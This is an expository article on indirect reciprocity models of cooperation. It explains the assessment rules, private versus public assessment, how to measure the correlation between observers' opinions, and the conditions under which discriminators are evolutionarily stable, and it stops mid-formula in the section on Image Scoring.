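# How observers come to share opinions in indirect reciprocity: joint observation, gossip and public assessment

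## Reputation-based cooperation and why observers need to agree

Indirect reciprocity is a mechanism by which cooperation can last among people who may never meet twice. Someone who helps a stranger gains a good name with those who learn of it, and one of them may help him later. In direct reciprocity, by contrast, the recipient returns the favour. Researchers study the mechanism with evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviours spread when people copy whoever does well. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, counts trading on eBay, where customers rate their partners, among the unplanned large-scale experiments. All such systems depend on people's opinions of one another, and for years most theoretical work did not address the problem that these opinions can differ.

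### The donation game and its players

The standard model is the donation game. Two players are drawn at random from a large population and randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor can help, which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. With the commonly used values b = 5 and c = 1, if everyone helps, a player gains a net 4 from one turn as donor and one as recipient. But in any single game the donor is better off by 1 if he refuses, so refusal spreads when it has no consequences.

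Most models let three strategies compete. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) help everyone, and unconditional defectors (ALLD) help no one. Discriminators help players they consider good and refuse those they consider bad, which makes a good reputation worth the sacrifice of helping. Models usually test whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare players using another strategy cannot displace it. Discriminators face threats from both other strategies. Defectors have an advantage because they give up nothing to help others. Unconditional cooperators do no direct harm, but if they replace discriminators, nobody is left to refuse defectors, who can then spread.

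Modellers who track opinions as well as payoffs use an image matrix, a table with a row for each observer and a column for each person judged. Each entry is good or bad, and each column records one person's reputation. Under public assessment, all the entries in a column are the same, so a single list of reputations could replace the matrix. Under private assessment, observers form their own opinions, so the entries in a column may differ. A population of 50 then has 2,500 entries and 2 to the power of 2,500 possible matrices. This makes private assessment much harder to calculate, which is why so much of the work on it relies on simulation.

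### Four ways to judge a donor

An assessment rule determines how an observer judges a donor, based on the donor's act and the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Four rules recur in the literature. The table gives the observer's new opinion of the donor in each case, following the definitions in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024).

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
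|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The rules differ only in how they judge a donor who meets a bad recipient. Image Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so a discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation. Other discriminators then refuse to help him and get bad reputations in turn. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, describe bad images spreading this way until nobody has a good one. Simple Standing fixes this by excusing donors who refuse to help bad recipients. Stern Judging requires donors to refuse, and gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient. Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets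 a bad reputation whether or not he helps.

If everyone agrees about everyone, only Simple Standing and Stern Judging among these four rules can support evolutionarily stable cooperation. Both belong to the "leading eight" rules, which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found in 2004 and 2006 by searching all 256 rules in a somewhat larger class, where the observer may also consider his earlier opinion of the donor. Sigmund points out that their stability result shows only that players who act differently cannot invade. It does not establish whether players who judge differently can.

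### How one disagreement spreads

Suppose everyone in a population thinks well of everyone else, except that Alice misread something Bob did and now considers him bad. She is then randomly chosen as the donor, with Bob as the recipient, and she refuses to help him. In her view she has acted correctly, at least under Simple Standing or Stern Judging.

Charlie, who is watching, thinks Bob is good, so he sees Alice refuse to help a good recipient. All four rules condemn this, and he now considers Alice bad. He has read the act and applied his rule correctly, and he and Alice may well use the same rule. Alice's error about Bob has given her a bad reputation with Charlie, who will refuse to help her the next time he has the chance.

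Other people missed the episode and still think Alice is good. If the next donor to meet her shares Charlie's view, he refuses to help her, and everyone who thinks Alice is good judges him bad. If he thinks she is good, he helps her, and what follows depends on the rule. Under Simple Standing, Charlie approves of help to anybody, so he and the people who think Alice is good agree about the donor, and the disagreement doesn't spread. Under Stern Judging, Charlie condemns the donor for helping a bad person, while the people who think Alice is good approve. The two groups therefore disagree about the donor under Stern Judging whether he helps or refuses.

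Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, distinguish two ways that disagreement about a recipient can do damage. It can harm the reputation of a donor who did nothing wrong, and it can lead observers to disagree about the donor too. A rule may limit the second effect without preventing the first. They also observe that a rule which approves of help regardless of the recipient creates agreement by itself, because everyone who correctly sees that a donor helped reaches the same verdict. Private assessment therefore does not always lead to wide disagreement. Agreement does not guarantee cooperation either. Image Scoring produces plenty of agreement, but in a population of discriminators, observers end up agreeing that everyone is bad.

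### The assumption of public assessment

In the early models, Alice and Charlie could not hold different opinions of the same player. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's work, as Sigmund explains, a single player observes each interaction and all the others adopt the observer's verdict. The observer can still make a mistake, but everyone then shares it, and the columns of the image matrix stay uniform. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, a later paper on more forgiving strategies, interprets the same assumption as a central authority that monitors everyone and assigns reputations. The mathematics is consistent with either interpretation, and for a long time few modellers had to specify which one they meant.

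Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, name rapid gossip as the most common justification for assuming that observers agree, and add that the theory had no account of how gossip produces consensus. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* had similarly complained in 2012 that most studies tacitly assumed that gossip forms reputations, but very few modelled it. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, accept public assessment as reasonable where a central institution judges everyone or where gossip evens out opinions quickly, but consider both conditions rare in human populations.

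Assuming public assessment made the problem tractable, and researchers still use the assumption. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) characterise all the evolutionarily stable norms under public assessment with several types of error. Such results apply to a real system to the extent that its members share their opinions.

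### What happens without it

Satoshi Uchida's 2010 simulations showed how much had depended on the assumption that observers agree. He gave each player a private row in the image matrix and let only some of the population learn of each act. Sigmund, who reviews the results, calls them striking. Under Stern Judging, even the smallest departure from perfect information eventually made the matrix random, with good and bad equally likely in every cell. Players who used Simple Standing continued to agree about most of the others. Discriminators who used Image Scoring all ended up with bad reputations.

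Sigmund also gives a rough calculation that reproduces this ranking. It treats the opinions of donor and observer as independent, which is nearly true when few people see each act. If a fraction ε of intended gifts fails, the share of good opinions settles at 0 under Image Scoring, 1/(1 + √ε) under Simple Standing and 1/2 under Stern Judging. If one gift in a hundred fails, Simple Standing keeps about 91% of opinions good. These figures assume that everybody already discriminates, and they do not show that such a population could resist invaders.

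Uchida and Sasaki then proved the result for Stern Judging. In their model, a fraction of an infinite population observes each game, and each observer has a probability μ of making an assessment error, which means recording the opposite of what the rule prescribes. They derived equations for the share of good opinions and for the probability that two players both think well of a third. In the only meaningful solution, the share of good opinions is exactly one half, however small the error rate and however large the audience, except in the ideal case where everyone sees everything and nobody errs. In a simulated run with 100 players, 99% of them watching each game and errors in 1% of assessments, the matrix still had near-unanimous columns after 50 games but was disordered after 5,000.

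They trace the collapse to the lack of any mechanism in Stern Judging that repairs a mismatch. They overstate this slightly when they write that two observers who disagree about a player go on disagreeing whatever he does, because the observers will agree about him again once he acts towards a recipient on whom they agree. But in the meantime he has been a recipient himself, and the observers now also disagree about each donor who met him.

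The balance between the two is easy to work out if everyone sees every act. Let d be the probability that two observers disagree about a random person, and let e = 2μ(1 − μ) be the probability that exactly one of them errs in judging a donor. They will disagree about the donor if they disagreed about the recipient and this did not happen, or if they agreed and it did:

d = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

The solution is d = 1/2 for any positive error rate e, so more careful observers delay the decay but do not change where it ends. Errors keep adding disagreements, and the rule passes on old ones as fast as it removes them.

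At that point a donor's conduct no longer affects how many people think well of them, because half the population likes the recipient and approves of helping, while the other half dislikes the recipient and approves of refusing. With b = 5, c = 1 and a population almost entirely of discriminators, every player receives help half the time, which gives an average of 2.5 per turn as recipient. An unconditional cooperator loses 1 per turn as donor and nets 1.5, a discriminator loses 0.5 on average and nets 2, and a defector loses nothing and nets 2.5.

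Uchida and Sasaki examined one rule, whereas Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight under the same conditions. The donor and the recipient always learned what the donor had done, every other player learned it with probability 0.9, and anyone who learned it misread it with probability 0.05. Players did not exchange opinions. In the main experiment, each leading-eight strategy in turn competed with unconditional cooperators and defectors in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Players tended to imitate those with higher payoffs and very occasionally tried a strategy at random.

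Defectors dominated practically all the time in four of the eight contests, including those against Stern Judging, whose share rounded to 0.0%, and Simple Standing, which had 0.5%. Two other strategies reached 30% and 24%, in cycles where unconditional cooperators replaced the strategy, defectors replaced the cooperators, and the strategy then returned. A seventh dominated half the time, but its players considered everybody bad and never helped. Only "consistent standing", a relative of Stern Judging that expects a bad donor to help even a bad recipient, did well, with 89%. Even so, average cooperation with this strategy rarely exceeded 65% across a range of benefits, error rates and observation probabilities.

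Simple Standing's poor performance needs a separate explanation, because its players agree well with each other. Under this rule, any refusal to help a bad recipient counts as good, including one defector's refusal to help another. In a population with equal numbers of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors, discriminators using Simple Standing considered defectors good 31% of the time. Once defectors had taken over, hardly any newcomer could displace them. The damage in the 2018 results therefore comes partly from disagreement and partly from what a rule rewards when defectors are common.

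Hilbe and colleagues also calculated what happens when one player considers one other player bad and all other opinions are good, assuming no further errors. Under Simple Standing, the population always returns to full agreement, in a time proportional to its size. Under Stern Judging, it does so with probability 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of players, so the disagreement nearly always disappears. In the remaining cases, the player who began the disagreement ends up considering everyone else bad, and everyone else considers him bad. The "two polarized subgroups" mentioned in the Institute of Science and Technology Austria's press release (2018) are therefore this single player and the rest of the population.

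Recovery from a single disagreement is slow. For 50 players under Stern Judging, it takes about 175 interactions by the formula. At the main experiment's error and observation rates, each interaction adds more than two new misreadings, so about 400 would occur before the first disagreement was resolved. Testing a reputation system by planting one false opinion and watching it disappear therefore reveals little about how the system will behave under steady noise.

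### Three ways to share opinions, and what a modeller has to decide

The players in the 2018 model formed their opinions alone, and Hilbe and colleagues themselves suggested that rules which fail in private might sustain full cooperation if people shared and discussed what they know. There are three main ways to bring this about:

- Under joint observation several people witness the same act, so that their judgements at least start from the same event.
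- Through gossip observers pass opinions to one another, either between random peers or from a single source whom many consult.
- A public institution judges everyone and broadcasts its verdicts, as does the panel of observers that Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, place at the centre of their model.

Anyone who builds such a model must decide who sees each act and whether observers can talk before they act on their opinions. They must also decide whether errors are shared or made separately. If one mistaken report reaches everybody, they all agree on the same wrong opinion of one person, whereas the same number of mistakes made separately causes disputes like the one over Bob.

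Models differ in how they treat people who saw nothing. In the models of Uchida and of Hilbe and colleagues, these people keep their old opinion. In a 1998 model, Martin Nowak and Sigmund instead gave unknown players the benefit of the doubt. Discriminators in that model could hold off defectors if the probability of knowing a player's reputation exceeded c/b, or one in five with the values used here. Nowak and Sigmund write this probability as q, but in the other two models q is the chance of having seen a person's latest act, so a threshold derived for one q cannot be applied directly to the other.

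Agreement also depends on the assessment rule, which a modeller cannot choose separately from the audience and error rate, because the same audience and error rate leave observers largely in agreement under Simple Standing but in wide disagreement under Stern Judging. The level of agreement must therefore be calculated from the model. This matters because Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent, and that stability depends on how strongly opinions are correlated.

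## Measuring how far observers' opinions are correlated

This correlation can be measured with three probabilities, defined for a randomly chosen person, Bob, and two observers, Charlie and Alice. The probability that Charlie considers Bob good is h, which is also the share of good entries in the image matrix. If Charlie considers Bob good, the probability that Alice agrees is h_G. If Charlie considers Bob bad, the probability that Alice considers him good is h_B. When Charlie's opinion carries no information about Alice's, the three probabilities are equal. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0.

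### From three probabilities to one correlation

The two observers can disagree in two ways. Charlie considers Bob good and Alice considers him bad with probability h(1 − h_G). The reverse happens with probability (1 − h)h_B. Since both observers are random, swapping their names cannot change anything, so the two probabilities must be equal:

h(1 − h_G) = (1 − h)h_B

Any two of the quantities therefore determine the third. For example, if h = 0.8 and h_G = 0.9, then h_B = 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

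On its own, h_G is hard to interpret, because it is high in any population where observers approve of most people. The opinion correlation ρ compares the amount by which h_G exceeds h with the largest amount possible:

ρ = (h_G − h)/(1 − h)

In the example, ρ is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Substituting the identity above gives ρ = h_G − h_B, which is the probability that Alice considers Bob good when Charlie does, minus the probability that she considers him good when Charlie considers him bad. This is also the correlation coefficient between two observers' opinions, with good coded as 1 and bad as 0. Murase and Hilbe use h and h_G, which contain the same information.

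Other papers instead report the probabilities that observers agree and disagree. The table translates these probabilities using Kawakatsu and colleagues' notation, in which a tilde marks values after gossip.

| Two observers | In terms of h and h_G | In terms of h and ρ | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree that a person is good | h·h_G | h² + ρh(1 − h) | g₂ |
| agree that a person is bad | 1 − 2h + h·h_G | (1 − h)² + ρh(1 − h) | b₂ |
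| disagree | 2h(1 − h_G) | 2h(1 − h)(1 − ρ) | 2d₂ |

The probability that two observers disagree is 2d₂, not d₂. Krellner and Han write r for h and a for the total probability of agreement, g₂ + b₂. They also use a parameter d, defined by d² = 1 − (1 − a)/(2r(1 − r)). Substituting the expressions from the table gives d² = ρ, so d = 0.8 in their paper means a correlation of 0.64.

### Calculating the correlation from an image matrix

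For a population of N people, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each person i, find g_i, the share of the other N − 1 people who consider him good. Leave out his opinion of himself.
2. Average g_i over everyone. This gives h.
3. Average the squares of g_i. Call the result m.
4. Calculate h_G = [(N − 1)m/h − 1]/(N − 2), and then ρ.

The formula in the last step, from Murase and Hilbe, follows from counting pairs of observers. Of the N − 1 people who judge person i, (N − 1)g_i consider him good. If we pick one of them, (N − 1)g_i − 1 of the other N − 2 observers also consider him good. Averaging over everyone gives the probability that two different observers both consider a person good, and dividing by h gives h_G.

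Here is a matrix for five people, with 1 for good and 0 for bad:

| Observer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Share of good opinions | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean share is h = 0.6 and the mean square is m = 0.475. The formula gives h_G = (4 × 0.475/0.6 − 1)/3 = 0.722, so h_B = 0.417 and ρ = 0.31. Two observers both think someone is good 43% of the time, both think someone is bad 23% of the time, and disagree 33% of the time.

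In a very large population, h_G is m/h. Using that shortcut here would give 0.79 and a correlation of 0.48, which are too high because the shortcut also pairs each observer with himself, and he always agrees with himself. This raises ρ by (1 − ρ)/(N − 1). With 100 people and independent opinions, the increase is only 0.01, but in small groups it can make independent opinions look correlated.

A working reputation system rarely has a full matrix of opinions. If there are n_i opinions of person i, of which k_i are good, one can calculate h_G by counting pairs, as the sum of k_i(k_i − 1) over all people divided by the sum of k_i(n_i − 1). To cover the same pairs, h must be the sum of k_i(n_i − 1) divided by the sum of n_i(n_i − 1). Both figures give more weight to people with many ratings and leave out people with only one.

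In a simulation, the matrix needs time to settle. Murase and Hilbe, with 100 players and μ = 0.02, discarded the first 100,000 games and averaged over the next million. The averaging method can also distort the measured correlation. Krellner and Han give the example of two runs with independent opinions, one with h = 0.3 and one with h = 0.7. Observers agree 58% of the time in each. Pooling the runs gives h = 0.5, for which chance agreement is only 50%, so the pooled correlation is 0.16 even though the correlation within each run is zero. Averaging each person's share of good opinions over time before squaring it causes the opposite error, because it removes differences that existed at each moment.

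Murase and Hilbe's equations also provide a check on the code. In a population of discriminators, let x be the probability that an error-free observer disapproves of a donor. Under Simple Standing this happens only if the donor considers the recipient bad and the observer considers him good, so x = h(1 − h_G). Under Stern Judging a disagreement in either direction has this effect, so x = 2h(1 − h_G). In the long run, the share of good opinions must satisfy

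h = (1 − μ)(1 − x) + μx

provided that sharing opinions does not itself favour good or bad ones. If a Stern Judging simulation with μ = 0.02 gives h_G = 0.9, for example, h should be about 0.82.

### Why raw agreement misleads

If observers consider nearly everyone good, they will agree most of the time by chance, so how often they agree doesn't measure how correlated their opinions are. Suppose a single random observer updates his opinion after each game, which makes opinions independent. Under Simple Standing with μ = 0.02, Murase and Hilbe's formula gives h = h_G = 0.875. Two observers then agree 78% of the time, although ρ is 0.

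The problem gets worse as h approaches 1. For example, 100 people hold 9,900 opinions of one another, of which 99 might be bad. If all 99 concern the same person, observers always agree and ρ is 1. If they concern 99 different people, observers still agree 98% of the time, but ρ is about −0.01 (it can fall slightly below zero in a finite population). Raw agreement therefore differs by only two percentage points between a population where everyone thinks badly of the same person and one where no two people do.

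Krellner and Han avoid this problem by subtracting chance agreement, h² + (1 − h)², from observed agreement, and they treat an excess of at least 0.05 as significant. However, the excess cannot exceed 2h(1 − h), so if more than about 97.4% of opinions are good, even a unanimous population would miss their threshold. The correlation does not have this limit, but it becomes unstable near h = 1, where it depends on a few bad opinions, and is undefined at h = 1.

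### Correlation without coordination

In a large population, ρ equals the variance in the share of good opinions each person receives, divided by h(1 − h), the largest variance possible for that h. So opinions are correlated whenever some people are better regarded than others, whatever the reason. Krellner and Han similarly sketch a proof that splitting a uniformly regarded population into groups with different reputations always raises agreement, even if the average reputation stays the same.

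The differences may simply reflect how people behave. Suppose half the population always helps and the other half never does. Observers use Image Scoring and misjudge one act in ten, no two of them see the same act, and they never talk. About 90% of observers consider any given cooperator good, and about 10% consider any given defector good. This gives h = 0.5 and a mean square of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so h_G = 0.82 and ρ = 0.64.

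The observers' opinions are correlated even though they did not coordinate. If Charlie considers Bob good, Bob is a cooperator with probability 0.9, which makes it likely that Alice has also seen him help. Kawakatsu and colleagues include this effect in their model by calculating g₂ before any gossip, squaring each strategy's average reputation and weighting the result by the strategy's share of the population. In the example, the correlation is zero among cooperators alone or defectors alone.

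A donor can still use this correlation to predict others' opinions of Bob from his own. But a designer who measured 0.64 in such a population would be wrong to attribute it to a gossip channel or a rating page. In a simulation, one can calculate ρ separately for each strategy. In a working system, where nobody knows the members' strategies, one can compare opinions of the same people between pairs of observers who share a channel and pairs who don't. The distinction also matters for Murase and Hilbe's stability test, because h and h_G must come from a population with a single strategy.

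Identical players can produce the same numbers. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, studied a population of discriminators in which everyone sees every act and judges it separately. Under Image Scoring, half the players are considered good by a share 1 − μ of observers and the other half by a share μ. With μ = 0.1 this is again 90% and 10%. (Sigmund's figure of 0 for this rule assumed that only gifts could fail, whereas here errors also turn bad verdicts into good ones.)

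Players in the two halves differ only in whom they happened to meet last. Those who met someone they liked helped, and nearly everyone approved, while those who met someone they disliked refused and lost their good reputations. Following individuals over time distinguishes this population from a mix of cooperators and defectors, who keep their reputations. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's players move between the halves as they act, so each one's reputation averages 50% in the long run.

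### What the distribution of reputations adds

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki defined a person's "goodness" as the share of observers who consider that person good, and calculated its full distribution across the population for all four assessment rules. They tracked how a recipient's goodness determines the donor's next goodness, and approximated the long-run distribution as a sum of bell curves. The approximation closely matched simulations with 500 players and error rates of 10% in both acting and judging.

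Under Stern Judging, the distribution has one peak, at the average of 50%. Observers are equally divided about everyone, so the correlation between their opinions is zero even though they all watch every act. Image Scoring has the same average but two peaks. Under Shunning, the main peak is at μ, with smaller peaks at higher values approaching 50%.

Under Simple Standing, with μ = 0.02 and no mistakes in acting, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas predict that about 96% of people are considered good by 98% of the population. About 2% are considered good by 94%, and another 2% or so by only 4%. The people in this last group are discriminators who refused to help someone well regarded, as Alice did after she misread Bob's act. They have a worse reputation than anyone in a Stern Judging population, even though Simple Standing is the more lenient rule.

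In this population h is 0.96, h_G is 0.98 and ρ is about 0.46. These figures show that bad opinions are concentrated on certain people, but they don't reveal that nearly half of those opinions are about just 2% of the population. A person in that 2% will receive help only about 4% of the time until he next acts as a donor. Krellner and Han observe that players with the same strategy earn the same in the long run, since each is lucky and unlucky in turn. They add that a short run of bad luck could matter if players need a minimum income to survive.

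Quite different populations can have identical values of h and h_G. In the population from before, half the people each have the approval of 90% of observers, and the other half each have the approval of 10%. Suppose that in a second population everybody approves of 32% of people, nobody approves of another 32%, and observers are evenly split on each of the remaining 36%. Both populations have h = 0.5, h_G = 0.82 and ρ = 0.64. But the 90/10 population has a clear majority view of everyone, while all the disagreement in the second is about the 36%. If two separate panels of three random observers each voted on a random person, they would reach opposite verdicts about 5% of the time in the 90/10 population and 18% of the time in the second.

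For many purposes the two averages are still enough. Krellner and Han replace the true distribution with two groups, "lucky" and "unlucky", chosen to match h and ρ. When each player had at least a 25% chance of seeing an act, the median distance between predictions and simulations, taking average reputation and agreement together, was 0.003. Murase and Hilbe's stability test also needs only h and h_G, because a donor's prospects depend on how his opinion of the recipient relates to each observer's opinion taken separately.

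## Testing whether the correlation can hold cooperation stable

Once h and h_G are measured, one can test whether a population of discriminators resists players who act differently. Murase and Hilbe derive the test by working out what a single deviant, Alice, would earn among residents who all discriminate and use the same assessment rule. If every other way of acting earns her less than discriminating would, cooperation is stable against such deviants.

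Two quantities describe the assessment rule. Δ_G is the amount by which helping, rather than refusing, raises a donor's chance of a good verdict from an observer who considers the recipient good. Δ_B is the same amount for an observer who considers the recipient bad. With assessment errors, Δ_G is 1 − 2μ under all four rules. Δ_B is also 1 − 2μ under Image Scoring, 0 under Simple Standing and Shunning, and −(1 − 2μ) under Stern Judging, where helping a bad recipient costs a donor his good name. (Murase and Hilbe's supplement omits this minus sign, but their thresholds require it.)

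### When opinions are independent

Suppose first that only one person sees each act, so that observers' opinions of the same person are independent. Alice helps a proportion p of the recipients she meets. Charlie sees her meet Bob, and the probability that he considers Bob good is h, whatever Alice thinks of Bob. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good verdict by hΔ_G + (1 − h)Δ_B on average. If H₀ is the share of residents who would consider her good if she never helped, the share who actually do is

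H = H₀ + p[hΔ_G + (1 − h)Δ_B]

Discriminators help her with probability H, so for one turn as donor and one as recipient she earns

bH − cp = bH₀ + p{b[hΔ_G + (1 − h)Δ_B] − c}

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. Alice does best by always helping if the expression in braces is positive, and by never helping if it is negative. The derivation doesn't depend on how she chooses whom to help, so it covers deviants with strategies of any complexity. Murase and Hilbe checked it by simulating one deviant among 99 residents under each of the four rules, and the cooperation rates fell on the predicted lines.

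The table applies the formula with b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02.

| Residents' rule | h | Alice always helps | Alice discriminates | Alice never helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Simple Standing | 0.875 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Stern Judging | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Shunning | 0.02 | −0.8 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

Discriminating is never the best choice. It comes closest under Simple Standing, where defectors do badly and residents help each other 87.5% of the time, but an unconditional cooperator still earns 0.4 more than a resident.

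Alice can infer nothing about Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own. She would like to help the people Charlie considers good and refuse those he considers bad, because his judgment affects how others treat her. But if she helps only the people she considers good herself, Charlie sees her as helping at random, so she gains nothing by discriminating. She should help everyone, including people she considers bad, if help earns enough goodwill on average to cover its cost, and help no one otherwise.

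A player who helps at random, with the same average probability as the residents, therefore earns exactly what they earn. Among residents who use Simple Standing, such a player helps 87.5% of the time, whoever the recipient is. The residents cannot tell him from one of their own, however many such players there are, so such players can spread by chance.

Discriminating is a best reply only if the reward for helping exactly equals its cost, in which case all strategies earn the same. Under the Generous Scoring norm, which meets this condition, observers approve of all help and also approve of a refusal with probability 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b], or about 79% with the values above. Residents then help each other 97.5% of the time and earn 3.9. A defector earns the same, because he receives help 78% of the time and never helps. Selection therefore doesn't remove defectors, and cooperation is only neutrally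 stable. Glynatsi and colleagues found norms under public assessment that also fix the payoff of any deviant. They compare these norms to the zero-determinant strategies of direct reciprocity, which let a player set his partner's payoff.

Adding more reputation levels does not help either. Murase and Hilbe extend the proof to any number of levels, and when they simulated two three-level norms that are stable under public assessment, deviants' payoffs again followed a straight line. They say the conclusion also holds for rules that consider the donor's earlier reputation and for "dual-reputation updates", where observers judge the recipient as well as the donor.

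For dual updates, however, this is true only while opinions remain independent, and judging recipients can itself make them correlated. Kobe University (2026) describes a model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers consider a recipient good if someone helps him and bad if someone refuses. An observer who sees Alice refuse Bob thus adopts her opinion of him without talking to her. Tham's team searched more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative, all of which update the recipient's reputation in some form.

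### The two conditions for correlated opinions

If opinions are correlated, Alice's view of Bob is evidence of Charlie's, who considers Bob good with probability h_G if she does and h_B if she doesn't. The reward for helping now differs between people she likes and people she dislikes, so the calculation has to treat them separately:

α_G = h{b[h_GΔ_G + (1 − h_G)Δ_B] − c}

α_B = (1 − h){b[h_BΔ_G + (1 − h_B)Δ_B] − c}

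Each expression in braces is the net gain from helping one recipient, and the factor in front of it is the share of recipients to whom it applies. Murase and Hilbe write the two formulas without h_B, but their versions are equivalent to these. Apart from a constant, Alice's payoff is α_G times the probability that she helps someone she considers good, plus α_B times the probability that she helps someone she considers bad.

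Discriminating is therefore her best choice if α_G is above 0, meaning she gains by helping people she considers good, and α_B is below 0, meaning she loses by helping people she considers bad. If the first condition fails, she should stop helping people she considers good, as a defector does. If the second fails, she should also help people she considers bad, as an unconditional cooperator does. When both hold, deviants who help with some intermediate probability also earn less than residents.

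Subtracting one expression in braces from the other shows what the correlation contributes. Since h_G − h_B = ρ, the difference is

bρ(Δ_G − Δ_B)

The cost c must lie between the expected reward for helping someone Alice considers good and the expected reward for helping someone she considers bad. The difference between these rewards is bρ(Δ_G − Δ_B). With independent opinions it is zero, so no value of c can lie between them, which is the instability result again. The difference grows with the correlation ρ and with how much the rule distinguishes between good and bad recipients. For the same ρ, it is twice as large under Stern Judging as under Simple Standing.

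Under public assessment, the conditions reduce to bΔ_G > c and bΔ_B < c, which Murase and Hilbe (2023) had already derived for that case in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*.

A modeller can apply this test without simulating invaders, by running the chosen model with discriminators alone, measuring h and h_G, and substituting them into the conditions. The test applies however the opinions became correlated, provided that the process that correlates them does not itself raise or lower the average opinion.

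### Stern Judging passes with little cooperation

Under Stern Judging the condition on α_B always holds, because helping someone Alice considers bad is more likely to damage her reputation than to improve it, or at best makes no difference. Unconditional cooperators are therefore no threat, and everything depends on α_G. Substituting the values of Δ_G and Δ_B gives

b(1 − 2μ)(2h_G − 1) > c

With b/c = 5 and μ = 0.02, h_G must exceed ½(1 + 0.2/0.96), or about 0.604. The corresponding h comes from the long-run equation for the share of good opinions, which for Stern Judging can be rearranged as

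h = (1 − μ)/[1 + 2(1 − 2μ)(1 − h_G)]

At the threshold, this gives h = 0.98/1.76, or about 0.557, and so ρ = (0.604 − 0.557)/(1 − 0.557), or about 0.107.

This correlation is very weak. Two observers disagree about a random person 44% of the time, compared with 50% if they formed opinions by tossing coins. But the correlation is enough to make defection unprofitable when the benefit is five times the cost, because even a slightly better than random guess at Charlie's opinion is then worth having. Kawakatsu and colleagues had found the same threshold by a different method, expressed as a minimum gossip duration, though they considered only unconditional cooperators and defectors as invaders.

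Discriminators help the people they consider good, so h is also the cooperation rate. At the threshold, donors help only about 56% of the time. The table shows how cooperation and payoffs change as the correlation rises.

| ρ | h_G | Cooperation rate (h) | A resident earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.107 | 0.604 | 56% | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| 0.31 | 0.79 | 70% | 2.80 | 1.54 |
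| 0.41 | 0.88 | 80% | 3.20 | 1.06 |
| 0.54 | 0.95 | 90% | 3.60 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 3.92 | 0.20 |

A population just above the threshold is stable, but its members earn little more than half the payoff of 4 they would get under full cooperation. To reach 90% cooperation, the correlation must be about five times the minimum for stability. So a designer has to test separately whether defectors can invade and whether the population cooperates enough to be worth protecting.

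A higher benefit makes the first test easier to pass but does not help with the second. With b/c = 2, Stern Judging needs a correlation of 0.27 to keep defectors out, and the cooperation rate at that threshold is 67%. With b/c = 10, a correlation of 0.05 is enough, but the cooperation rate there is only 53%.

Shunning is a more extreme case. If everyone agrees about everyone, it satisfies both conditions with b = 5 and c = 1, since bΔ_G is 4.8 and bΔ_B is 0. But only half of opinions under this rule are good in the long run, so the cooperation rate is 50% even though agreement is perfect and the rule is stable.

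### Why the threshold differs between rules

The figure of 0.604 applies only to Stern Judging at one error rate and one ratio of benefit to cost. Under Simple Standing, h_G is 0.875 even when opinions are independent, and cooperation is unstable all the same. The danger there comes from unconditional cooperators, so α_B decides the matter. Since Δ_B is 0, the condition is

b(1 − 2μ)h_B < c

Under Simple Standing, with b/c = 5 and μ = 0.02, the probability h_B that Charlie considers Bob good when Alice considers him bad must be below 0.208. Otherwise Alice should help Bob in case Charlie considers him good, because helping won't hurt her reputation with Charlie even if Charlie considers Bob bad. Getting h_B below 0.208 requires ρ to exceed 0.79, more than seven times the value Stern Judging requires. Even when everyone sees every act, ρ is only 0.46. A Simple Standing population that meets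 the condition cooperates at least 97.5% of the time.

The two rules fail the test in different ways, so these figures don't show which rule is better. When Simple Standing fails, residents still help each other at least 87.5% of the time, and the first invaders are players who help even more. Cooperation suffers later, if so many players help unconditionally that defectors can prosper. When Stern Judging fails, defectors can invade immediately, and cooperation is already barely above 50%.

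A higher benefit makes Stern Judging easier to stabilise, because helping people Alice likes becomes more rewarding, but it makes Simple Standing harder to stabilise, because there is more to gain by helping people she dislikes.

### Image Scoring fails at any correlation

Under Image Scoring, Δ_G and Δ_B are equal, so the two conditions become

α_G = h[b(1 − 2μ) − c]

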